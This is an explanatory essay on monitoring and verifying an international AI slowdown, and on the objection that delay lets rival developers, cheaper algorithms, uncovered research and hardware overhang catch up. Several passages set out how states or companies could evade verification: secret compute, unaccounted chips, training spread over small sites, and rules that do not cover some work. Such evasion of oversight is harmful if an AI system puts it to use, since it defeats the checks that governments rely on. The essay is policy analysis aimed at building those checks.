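# Monitoring an AI slowdown, and the argument that delay lets alternatives catch up

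## What a slowdown would restrict, and what could catch up

An AI slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier AI development. The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given date and the work that extends them. A pause is a slowdown in which capability work, the effort to make systems more capable, stops for a time.

Proposals for an AI slowdown moved into mainstream politics in the summer of 2026. Most rely on monitoring, which means collecting information about AI development, such as where chips are and what they run. Verification means using that information to judge whether a company or country is keeping to a stated rule. The dispute is about what happens while the companies at the frontier hold back. Other developers and other methods keep improving during that time, and some may come to do what the slowed systems would have done.

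### The inputs to progress

Every AI system depends on compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, run and study their systems, in practice chips, data centres and electricity. Algorithms are the design of a model and the procedure for training it. Data is the material a model learns from, such as text, code, images and, increasingly, the output of other AI systems. Algorithmic progress is improvement in algorithms that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Engineers measure that compute in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a chip).

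Outsiders can observe compute far more easily than the other inputs. An algorithm may be a few lines of code or an idea in a researcher's head, and a thief can copy a dataset without the owner noticing. Advanced chips, by contrast, come from a few factories and run by the thousands in buildings that draw as much power as a town. Friedman criticizes one of the plans below in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, but grants that large data centres, chip production and power infrastructure are easier to observe than ordinary software work.

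Compute also matters a great deal to the result. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls it the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and favours export controls on chips, so its ranking is not neutral.

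Observers can see a data centre without knowing what it does. According to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an op-ed in The New Indian Express, a data centre training its own successor looks from outside "exactly like one answering questions about recipes".

### What a rule can hold down

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has written down a simple account of how compute turns into progress, and it is useful for seeing where a rule could bite. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a company divides its chips among serving customers (the trade calls this inference), capability research and safety research. A chip busy with one of these is not available for the others. Progress then follows a formula:

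speed of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the installed compute, x is the share used for capability research, F is the capability already reached, and φ(F) is how productive research is with models of that capability. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times the research compute only doubles the speed. He lets φ rise tenfold between a model that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field, because stronger models help build the next ones. People in the field call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and it causes much of the current alarm. Gan assumed these values for a scenario rather than measuring them.

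The rules now under discussion act on different parts of the formula. In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, laid out four options for American law. The bluntest would make companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which sets x to zero and amounts to a pause. A milder rule would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving 5% for capability work. A third would allow only older models to help with AI research, for instance those that finished training at least nine months earlier, which holds down φ instead of x. The most ambitious would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe and would cap that risk, at 1% a month in the group's example. Limits on chips would act on K.

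On Gan's assumptions, a fixed limit on the share of compute used for capability research can lose its effect as total compute grows. The company in his model puts half its compute into capability research at full speed. Cutting that share to 5% would slow its progress to about a third of its former speed, rather than a tenth, because speed in the model is proportional to the square root of research compute. Installed compute doubles every six months, so new chips alone would restore the old speed, at the same level of capability, in about twenty months. The AI Futures Project wants regulators to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares accordingly, which would solve this problem if the measurements were good enough.

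### Who slows down

In a unilateral slowdown, one company or one country holds back while the rest continue. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that American AI leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic has taken the same position. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the company reasons that a lab that stops by itself falls behind without making the world much safer, so any pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

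Countries face the same problem. The leader here is the developer or country at the frontier, and the follower is the one closest behind it. In Gan's model, a leader that progresses more slowly than the follower does through its own research loses its place unless it reaches the finish first. The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about acting alone, arguing that American restraint would slow China too. Chinese companies would have less advanced algorithms to steal and weaker models to distil, which means training their own systems on a stronger model's outputs.

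A slowdown agreed among competing companies removes some of the pressure, but it may break antitrust law and binds only the companies that join. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

A mutual slowdown between states reaches further. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. If those shares are right, an agreement between the United States and China could cover about 90% of the world's AI compute.

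### The proposals of 2026

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development at the frontier. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi points out that the signatories want mechanisms ready for future use and do not call for a change of pace now. This request is narrower than many readers took it to be. In August, IFP, a policy institute in Washington, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

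Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, with enough time for companies to make each model safe and for the evaluators to confirm it.

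Amodei set out four ascending levels of agreement with China. The New Indian Express describes the lowest as a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and the highest as a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he modeled on SALT, the American-Soviet arms limitation talks. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has an instrument that measures the rate of self-improvement.

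Amodei does not seem to regard the top level as a goal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits, audits and embedded evaluators.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July, includes a pause. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, from 2030 to 2040. According to Gan's summary, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only at audited sites.

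*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is stricter. It would limit training compute and research, and track chips, until developers can build superintelligence safely. Its drafters concede that the United States would give up its lead and that verification could leak sensitive information.

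### Where governments stand

The US government opposes a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes President Trump's refusal to his belief that AI is a contest with China that America wins by regulating little. Congress is divided and has not acted. Officials have still held back particular products. Fortune reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Those measures restricted access to finished models but did not restrict research.

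At the end of September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise of self-regulation that he described as morally binding. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). He has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. But the government's own testing centre is in poor shape. In November the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader, received $10 million a year and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026).

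On December 3, officials met the companies behind the Accord and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. Since October, then, there has been progress on checking compliance but none on slowing development. The day after the meeting, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that Trump still maintains that nobody can slow AI development.

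*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect American dominance (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) concludes that China will not sign a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

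### What could catch up

Alternatives are other developers and technical approaches that could come to do what the slowed systems do. The most familiar are rival developers, such as Chinese companies during an American slowdown, or companies in a third country during a Chinese-American one. A follower gains from its own research and from diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge through publication, hiring, copying or theft. Gan models diffusion as closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month, so a follower gains less from it as it catches up.

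More efficient methods weaken any limit that regulators set in chips or FLOP, because the same permitted amount yields more capability each year. The AI Futures Project admits that even under its strictest option, people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data to use after the pause.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the plan's inspectors would account for at least 98.5% of each side's chips, leaving up to 1.5% unaccounted for. Older chips and unfamiliar designs could also escape the count. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds that the longer the pause lasts, the greater the risk that a covert project succeeds.

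Other research directions are the hardest to assess. A rule on large training runs may not cover work on getting more out of an existing model by running it for longer, or on designs that could learn from far less data. No one knows whether any such work would lead to the frontier, but a slowdown would give researchers a reason to investigate.

Protective technologies can also mature during a slowdown. Safety research can continue while capability work is paused, and in Gan's scenario one year of this cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. He fitted that figure to a judgement by the AI Futures Project about how much regulation could reduce risk, so it illustrates the mechanism and is not evidence of its size. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them,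 but that an extra year or two would be valuable now. Verification tools also need time. The techniques for detecting nuclear tests came out of years of funded work and joint American-Soviet experiments, and amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, wants AI researchers to follow that precedent. The disagreement is therefore over whether protective technologies or the alternatives that could catch up would gain more from delay.

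Supporters of a monitored slowdown argue that it is safer than racing because each party can check that the others are slowing down too. They expect monitoring to work well enough that protective work gains more from the extra time than the alternatives do.

Critics hold that delay gives rival developers, cheaper methods and unmonitored hardware time to catch up. They expect monitoring to cover the most visible part of AI development while progress moves to parts that inspectors cannot see.

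## The case that monitoring makes a slowdown safer

Two countries might both prefer slower AI development and still race, because neither can tell whether the other has slowed down. Supporters of monitoring start from this problem. The most detailed work on it is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), in which Harack, Trager and colleagues, a large group led from Oxford, argue that verification detects breaches, deters them and lets parties that comply prove it. One co-author, Aaron Scher, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write its draft treaty.

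Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the broader argument for slowing down in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* His basic point is that alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, takes time. He wants countries to develop the means to slow AI development now, so that they can use them if stronger evidence of danger appears.

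Monitoring could make a slowdown safer in three ways. It could remove the fear that a rival is racing in secret, reveal a breach early enough for others to respond, and give governments evidence for deciding whether to adjust or end the slowdown. A monitoring system might do one of these well and fail at the others.

### Removing the fear of a secret race

States seldom limit a technology they value unless they can check that others do the same. Harack and colleagues point out that states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention went ahead without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers did not expect covert violations to threaten them seriously. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, since no country could hide a fleet under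 construction. AI may carry very high stakes, and most of the work on it is invisible from outside, so governments would probably want strong proof that others were complying.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about the work done in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Their assumptions were pessimistic, including that developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithmic progress may be rapid. Still, nobody has built such a verification system at scale, and the forecast depends on engineering that has not yet been done.

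Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, argues that verification would let the United States and China pace AI development without naive trust. It says one country could, for example, prove to another that certain chips are used only to run finished models, not to train any, or that the model a company uses for its own research has passed agreed tests. Amodo builds equipment for such checks, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

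### When mutual restraint is stable

Carlsmith uses a simple example to show what assurance could achieve. Two countries can each build superintelligence. If one builds it and its rival does not, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order led by the builder. If the rival builds it first, the country puts the chance of extinction at 60% and the chance of an order led by the rival at 40%. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10%, and the world order that follows is worth something between the other two.

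A country that expects its rival to rush has a strong reason to rush too, because being first lowers the risk and leads to a better world if people survive. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and victory may not be worth that. So each country wants to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A prisoner's dilemma is worse because each side gains by rushing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither rushed.

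Which of these games the two countries are in depends on how bad a victory by the rival would be. Carlsmith leaves that open, but a little arithmetic on his percentages shows where the line falls. Let a country value its own world order at 1, extinction at 0 and a rival-led order at v. If the shared order is worth the average of the two, restraint is the best reply to restraint when

0.9 × (1 + v)/2 > 0.5

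This holds when v is above about 0.11. A government that thinks a rival's victory is barely better than extinction would rush even if it were certain that the rival had stopped.

Above that line, a country also has to be confident enough that its rival is holding back. If each is equally likely to finish first when both rush, the confidence it needs is as follows.

| Value of a rival-led order (own order = 1) | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
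|---|---|
| 0.8 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 84% |
| below 0.11 | no level is enough |

A government that values a rival-led order half as much as its own could hold back if it saw roughly even odds that its rival was holding back too, and ordinary intelligence work might give it that much confidence. A government that values a rival-led order a fifth as much as its own has to be 84% sure, and would probably want inspections first. On these numbers, monitoring helps most when countries distrust each other a good deal but would still rather live under a rival-led order than die.

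Even the prisoner's dilemma in the last row can change if the rival has time to react. Take a government that sees no value in a rival-led order. Mutual restraint is worth 0.45 to it, rushing alone 0.5, and a race between the two 0.25. If there is more than a one-in-five chance that the rival notices the breach and joins the race, cheating is worth less than restraint. That assumes each side is equally likely to win the race. If the cheat's head start gave it a four-in-five chance of winning, the chance of detection would have to be above one half. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that fast, accurate detection with a credible threat of enforcement can keep cooperation stable.

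Carlsmith takes the game theory largely from Katja Grace. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) describes a version in which a side that builds AI loses one unit. If either side builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides each lose ten, and if only one builds and both survive, the builder takes ten from the other. If the other side abstains, building loses one unit on average and abstaining loses nothing. If the other side builds, building loses six on average and abstaining loses ten. Grace says she made these numbers up, and she uses them to show that danger alone can turn an arms race into a stag hunt.

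Another of Grace's models casts doubt on the rule that a country should always race if its rival does. In this model, half of a country's safety work also benefits its rival, and unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. With the settings she chose, a country does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though its rival puts all its effort into speed and is sure to win.

Monitoring cannot help much with a government that does not believe in the danger. Carlsmith admits that such a government may race ahead regardless of what others do, and may not want an agreement in which everyone slows down. He also worries that governments would keep racing to improve algorithms, since research is much harder to check than chips.

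### Warning in time to respond

A breach does less harm if the other parties learn of it while they can still act. Nuclear inspectors work with a "breakout time", roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon, which affects how often they have to inspect. For AI, the danger is a secret advance, meaning hidden capability work that a party continues in breach of an agreement. The response window is the time a country has to detect that work and act before the rival overtakes it.

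Proving that no secret work exists is much harder than proving that some does. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can demonstrate an AI capability by using it, but can hardly show that it has no hidden team. They would therefore start with declarations, which make an agreement easier to check, a point they credit to Mauricio Baker, another verification researcher. Inspectors would check the declared chips and sites, as in Plan A, while intelligence services looked for undeclared ones.

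The supply of advanced chips is finite, so each chip that inspectors account for reduces the maximum size of a secret project. Secret chip production would undermine this limit, but it would be expensive, and a country that spends heavily on declared production has less money and fewer engineers for a hidden programme.

Detecting a breach is of little use to a country that cannot respond to it. Carlsmith thinks that enforcing an agreement may require cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort, and that the parties could deliberately build approved data centres in places open to attack. This would make cheating riskier, but it could also lead to a war between great powers.

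Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists accusations of cheating among the ways an agreed pause could set off a conflict. Good monitoring should reduce this danger, because a country that has kept to the rules could clear itself.

### Adjusting or ending a slowdown on evidence

Carlsmith prefers something like the "responsible scaling policies" of AI companies, under which each more capable generation of models has to meet safety conditions before work continues. He does not picture a single pause during which researchers solve the problem permanently. At every stage, regulators would consider the systems themselves and what others were doing, then decide whether the benefits of further delay outweighed the drawbacks. If unapproved projects were catching up, it might make sense to change the standard for going ahead.

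One of Bostrom's models shows the value of deciding on evidence. A developer has a system ready to launch but does not know how dangerous it is. The chance of catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at the start. Safety work gradually lowers the true risk, and each time it has fallen by a fifth, the developer runs another test. The system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk, so a very dangerous one tends to fail repeatedly.

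The best policy in this model is to launch early when the tests go well and to wait when they go badly. A developer who follows this policy launches sooner in some scenarios, and at lower risk in others, than a developer who has no tests. The tests can identify a terrible system, but they usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom adds that they help only if the people in charge base the launch decision on the results.

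His model covers testing a system but not watching a rival. The two are connected because a country whose tests fail will find it easier to keep waiting if it can see that its rival is waiting too.

Some campaigners want a slowdown to last until there is something like a formal proof of safety. Carlsmith thinks this sets the bar too high, because other dangers continue during the wait. He also expects countries to be less willing to join an agreement with no serious plan for letting work resume.

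### What the extra time is for

The main use of the extra time is safety research. Carlsmith gives no figure for how long this would take, but he expects it to take a very long time if the problem is hard and only people work on it, since human researchers are scarce and slow. He therefore puts most of his hope in AI systems that do alignment research. An agreement would have to permit models capable enough for this and plenty of compute to run them, and inspectors would have to tell alignment research apart from capability research.

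Others could use the slowdown to build better verification tools. Harack and colleagues think that, with focused work, engineers might need as little as several months to design and install devices that attach to a data centre's network. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock. Amodo describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

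Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead want to use the time to enhance human intelligence first, because they doubt that even today's most brilliant people are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects any biological route to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the method, create the enhanced people, and then wait for them to do the research.

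A faster alternative might be whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. Carlsmith cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this, so a large increase in effort could speed it up. Even with a lot of help from AI, he expects it to take longer than building capable AI systems for alignment research.

These estimates matter because a slowdown may not last. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling compute could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and potentially a fair bit longer. He thinks those first years would be the most valuable for safety research. But a few years would probably be too short for biological enhancement, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's call for a ban of unlimited duration.

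### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. People it could have saved would therefore die during a slowdown. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient can die in the meantime.

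His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. With the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old they could expect about 1,400. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This is less shocking than it looks, because people can also launch after a delay. When Bostrom includes the option to wait while safety improves, the best delay is usually under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Very fast progress favours an early launch because the danger soon falls, and very slow progress often does too because waiting achieves little.

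He also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios the best course is to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full release. Monitoring would be hardest during such a pause, because the system would be finished and whoever released it first would gain a large reward.

Carlsmith accepts that delay does harm but thinks Bostrom overstates it. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death at 2.5%, based on 40 remaining years of life. Carlsmith divides the roughly 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people and gets 0.75%. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. Waiting even one year then slightly reduces a person's chance of living to see a safe launch if Bostrom's figure is right, whereas under Carlsmith's each additional year of waiting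 raises that chance for about ten years. For a delay of a few years, Carlsmith's figure is closer to the share of people who would die each year, although it would rise as today's population aged.

The calculation changes again if future generations count. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year, so by this calculation another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, but perhaps not for decades.

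Bostrom's paper considers only people now alive, among whom the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. Haggstrom is not persuaded. In *full speed ahead*, he says that he is 58 and fears AI may kill him before he turns 65, and he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

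### Inspection can leak secrets

Inspectors may learn things that weaken the country they inspect. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, citing *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020). Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers planning to attack him. In AI, a list of chip locations could help an enemy choose targets, and a leaked training method could help a rival catch up.

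Supporters hope to have computers do much of the inspecting. Both sides would examine a checking program line by line and run it on the private data, and the program would reveal only the result. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) cites a demonstration by Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which each party kept its data hidden from the others. Harack thinks existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets from a determined effort by the United States or China, so he also proposes a neutral data centre under joint control.

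Carlsmith raises a harder problem. Suppose an agreement lets a country build a more capable system once an international body has judged it safe. When the United States submits its evidence, the body's staff need to see the American algorithms to assess it. Some of the staff are Chinese, or may secretly work for China, so the United States would have to assume that its methods will leak at once. If China has a hidden programme, it can use those methods on any chips the inspectors have missed. The approval process would then speed up the secret advance that the agreement is meant to prevent, and shorten how long a slowdown could safely last.

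One option is for the parties to share their algorithms openly, but the leader would then give up its advantage in methods, which its security services would find very hard to accept. Another is to approve nothing. The treaty that Scher and his co-authors proposed aims only to halt progress, so it could postpone the question while the halt lasted. Carlsmith also mentions more neutral evaluators and AI-assisted checks that reveal less, but doesn't claim that either would work.

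Automated checks work for rules that a program can test, such as whether certain chips ran only an approved model. Deciding whether a new system is safe enough may require human judgement, and Harack and colleagues leave open how far automated checks could replace people. The leakage objection is therefore weaker against checking that everyone has stopped than against deciding jointly when to start again.

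### Monitoring can concentrate power

Of the ways restraint could do harm, Carlsmith worries most that it could put too much power in too few hands. He worries less about regulation within one country. America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers still compete. An AI regulator could likewise approve models without owning them.

No neutral authority of that kind exists between countries. Governments might merge their work into one international project, or one country might use overwhelming military strength to hold back the rest. In either case, whoever controlled AI would also control the limits on it. Checking for secret research could also require surveillance of scientists around the world, which Carlsmith finds much more frightening than inspecting chips. Bostrom adds that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world toward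 totalitarianism. An exemption for national security would also be dangerous, because AI work would move into the military, where there is less public oversight.

Supporters reply that AI can concentrate power without any slowdown, if one company or government gets far enough ahead. Carlsmith suggests that fear of this could persuade even governments that doubt the risk of extinction to accept limits. He would divide oversight among several independent bodies, require them to publish what they do, and set an expiry date for their powers. The AI Futures Project also wants to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). No one has tried these safeguards in an AI agreement between rival countries, and Carlsmith warns that the distribution of power could get worse during a pause.

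The remedies for leakage can make this problem worse. Countries that pool their algorithms in a single project have fewer secrets to keep from one another, but they also concentrate development in that project. A coalition that imposes limits on its adversaries can keep its own methods secret and decide alone when to build the next system.

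## The case that delay lets alternatives catch up

Many opponents of a pause agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Most of their arguments took shape in 2023, in an online debate among people who worried about AI but disagreed about what a pause would be. Some meant a six-month break from the largest training runs. Others meant a break just before AI became dangerous, a halt until a licensing agency existed, or a ban with no end date. Supporters complained that their opponents were attacking a temporary pause in a few countries, which hardly anyone had proposed. Opponents replied that any pause governments actually delivered would be partial and badly timed.

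One argument made against a pause in 2023 is now somewhat weaker. Safety researchers learn by testing their methods on real systems, and opponents feared that a pause would limit them to studying GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model, and weaker models. Today's models are far more informative to study, as Amodei points out. The other objections are that during a pause rivals would keep working, methods would get cheaper, researchers would move to work that the rule does not cover, and chips and ideas would accumulate until the pause ended.

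### Restraint by the careful leader

A company that fears its own technology is more likely than others to join a slowdown and to obey its rules. If only such companies slow down, developers who worry less will take over the frontier. Those developers will then make the most important decisions, and they are less likely to stop before a dangerous step or to accept the cost of making a powerful model safe.

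Slowing the leading companies can do harm even if their rivals are just as careful, because it lets those rivals catch up. A company with six competitors a month behind it has less time to stop and test than a company with one competitor a year behind.

A leader that slows down alone can wait only as long as its lead lasts. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this "burning a lead". A country two years ahead could stop for just under two years and still finish first, but only if it knew the size of its lead and the right moment to stop, and it probably would know neither. As the followers came closer, pressure to restart would grow, and the government might lift all at once the limits it had planned to lift in stages.

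Researchers and their work can also move to countries without limits. The researchers who worry least about the risks have the most reason to move, and a company can rent chips in those countries without moving anyone. Governments outside the agreement would have a strong incentive to attract this work. Tax havens have survived repeated attempts to close them because each gains from the money it attracts, and a haven for AI development might gain far more.

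The Trump administration makes the simplest version of this argument. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted the Treasury: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Carlsmith favours restraint but takes seriously the danger that democracies could lose their lead, either by regulating themselves more strictly than authoritarian countries do or through an international agreement that gives those countries time and technical knowledge. At worst, he thinks, an authoritarian state could gain permanent military and economic dominance. An agreement could in principle stop everyone where they are, but he would not be surprised if democracies lost some or all of their lead under a real one.

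Some advocates of preparing for a slowdown take this objection into account. IFP wants any new policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. It would also first try to lengthen the American lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and better protection against model theft. Even so, Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of IFP's report, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

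The main reply is that followers depend on the leader. *How to pace the US frontier* made this point about stolen algorithms and distillation, and *America First* extends it to open models, which anyone can download. It suggests that pacing American companies would probably slow open models in other countries too, based on a rough estimate the AI researcher Gavin Leech made after a release by the Chinese company Moonshot. It adds that American companies could keep their lead by publishing new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work by as much. The essay calls all this speculation. The last suggestion is also awkward for supporters of a slowdown, because continuing the work in private leaves much of the danger in place.

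A leader can also slow down without stopping. Under IFP's definition, "paced" automated AI research could still improve capabilities much faster than they improve today. The follower would then have to catch up with a leader that is still advancing, which is harder than reaching the level at which a leader has stopped. The objection is therefore strongest against a full pause in one country and weakest against a modest limit that the main rivals share.

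### Cheaper methods

Even if a government stops every training run above a certain size, a given level of capability can still come within reach of more people each year. Most improvements in algorithms start with small experiments or with ideas that researchers publish. If the largest companies stop at some level of capability, other developers can study what is already known, find ways to train with less compute, and eventually reach that level with a run below the size limit.

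Cheaper hardware has a similar effect. Suppose an international restriction makes computing ten times as expensive, and the price then halves every two to three years, roughly its historical rate. The price would return to its original level in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten this considerably. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years.

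Existing models can improve without a new large training run. Engineers can let a model try many answers and check its own work, or build software around it that divides a long task into steps. These techniques use a lot of compute when the model runs, so they become more useful as chips get cheaper. They would stay legal during a pause on training, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to develop them.

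Carlsmith replies that he expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need compute for experiments and fewer people would be working on capabilities. He adds that an agreement could tighten its limits as methods improve. He is fairly optimistic about enforcement inside a country that takes its own law seriously, since governments already ban some kinds of biological and chemical research with considerable success.

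The second answer also has a limit. If efficiency keeps improving, regulators who want to hold capability constant must keep lowering the threshold, until it covers computers that universities, small firms and households own. A policy that began with a few dozen data centres then requires surveillance of ordinary computing. In 2023, opponents of a pause thought this would lead either to a police state or to the pause's collapse. A two-year pause would end far short of either outcome, but a twenty-year pause would come much closer.

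### Work that the rule does not cover

Regulators have to define what they are restricting, and researchers respond to the definition. If the limit applies to models above a certain number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), a company can build a smaller model and use it more efficiently. If it applies to the compute for one training run, the company can use more compute to run the model after training. A longer pause gives investors more reason to consider designs that learn from much less data or that do not resemble today's language models at all.

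This matters for safety because much of the existing research concerns today's kind of model. Tests and monitoring methods designed for large language models may not work on something built differently. Inspectors would have a similar problem, since large training runs need many chips in one place or closely connected, and an unfamiliar method might not need them. In the worst case, a rule would hold back the systems researchers understand best and push talented people toward less familiar ones.

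Even research that supporters of a slowdown recommend could help alternatives catch up. Whole brain emulation, one suggested use for the extra time, relies on learning how the brain computes, and much of that knowledge would also help someone build AI modeled loosely on the brain. Carlsmith sees a possible benefit in this, because an AI with a more human-like design might be less alien and easier to trust. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

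Supporters also want people and money to move to safer work. Grace says that shifting effort away from the work that leads most directly to dangerous systems is one way to slow dangerous AI. IFP would encourage companies to move chips and staff from risky automated research to serving customers, safety work and applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Carlsmith discusses a more ambitious proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, to build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith doubts that tools could deliver as many of the benefits as Aguirre hopes.

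So both sides expect a slowdown to redirect work, but they disagree about where it would go. A rule that names dangerous activities, as IFP proposes, should leave fewer gaps than one that counts FLOP. But regulators would then have to recognise dangerous activities they have not seen before, which is harder than counting FLOP. The evidence for the objection that delay lets alternatives catch up is mostly about incentives. Its supporters can explain why researchers would look for a route to the frontier that the rules don't cover, but they cannot point to one known to work.

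### Overhang

An overhang is unused potential, such as chips or methods that accumulate during a pause and could produce a rapid jump when the pause ends. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes something similar in the early spread of the World Wide Web. The Web went from an obscure technical standard to a household name very quickly because many homes and offices already had computers, many of them with modems or network connections.

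*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates the worry about AI with a hypothetical ban in which governments stop all progress in AI capabilities for five years, then lift the ban completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can immediately train systems with much more compute than before once it ends. Capabilities then grow extremely fast, or even jump, until they return to their earlier trend.

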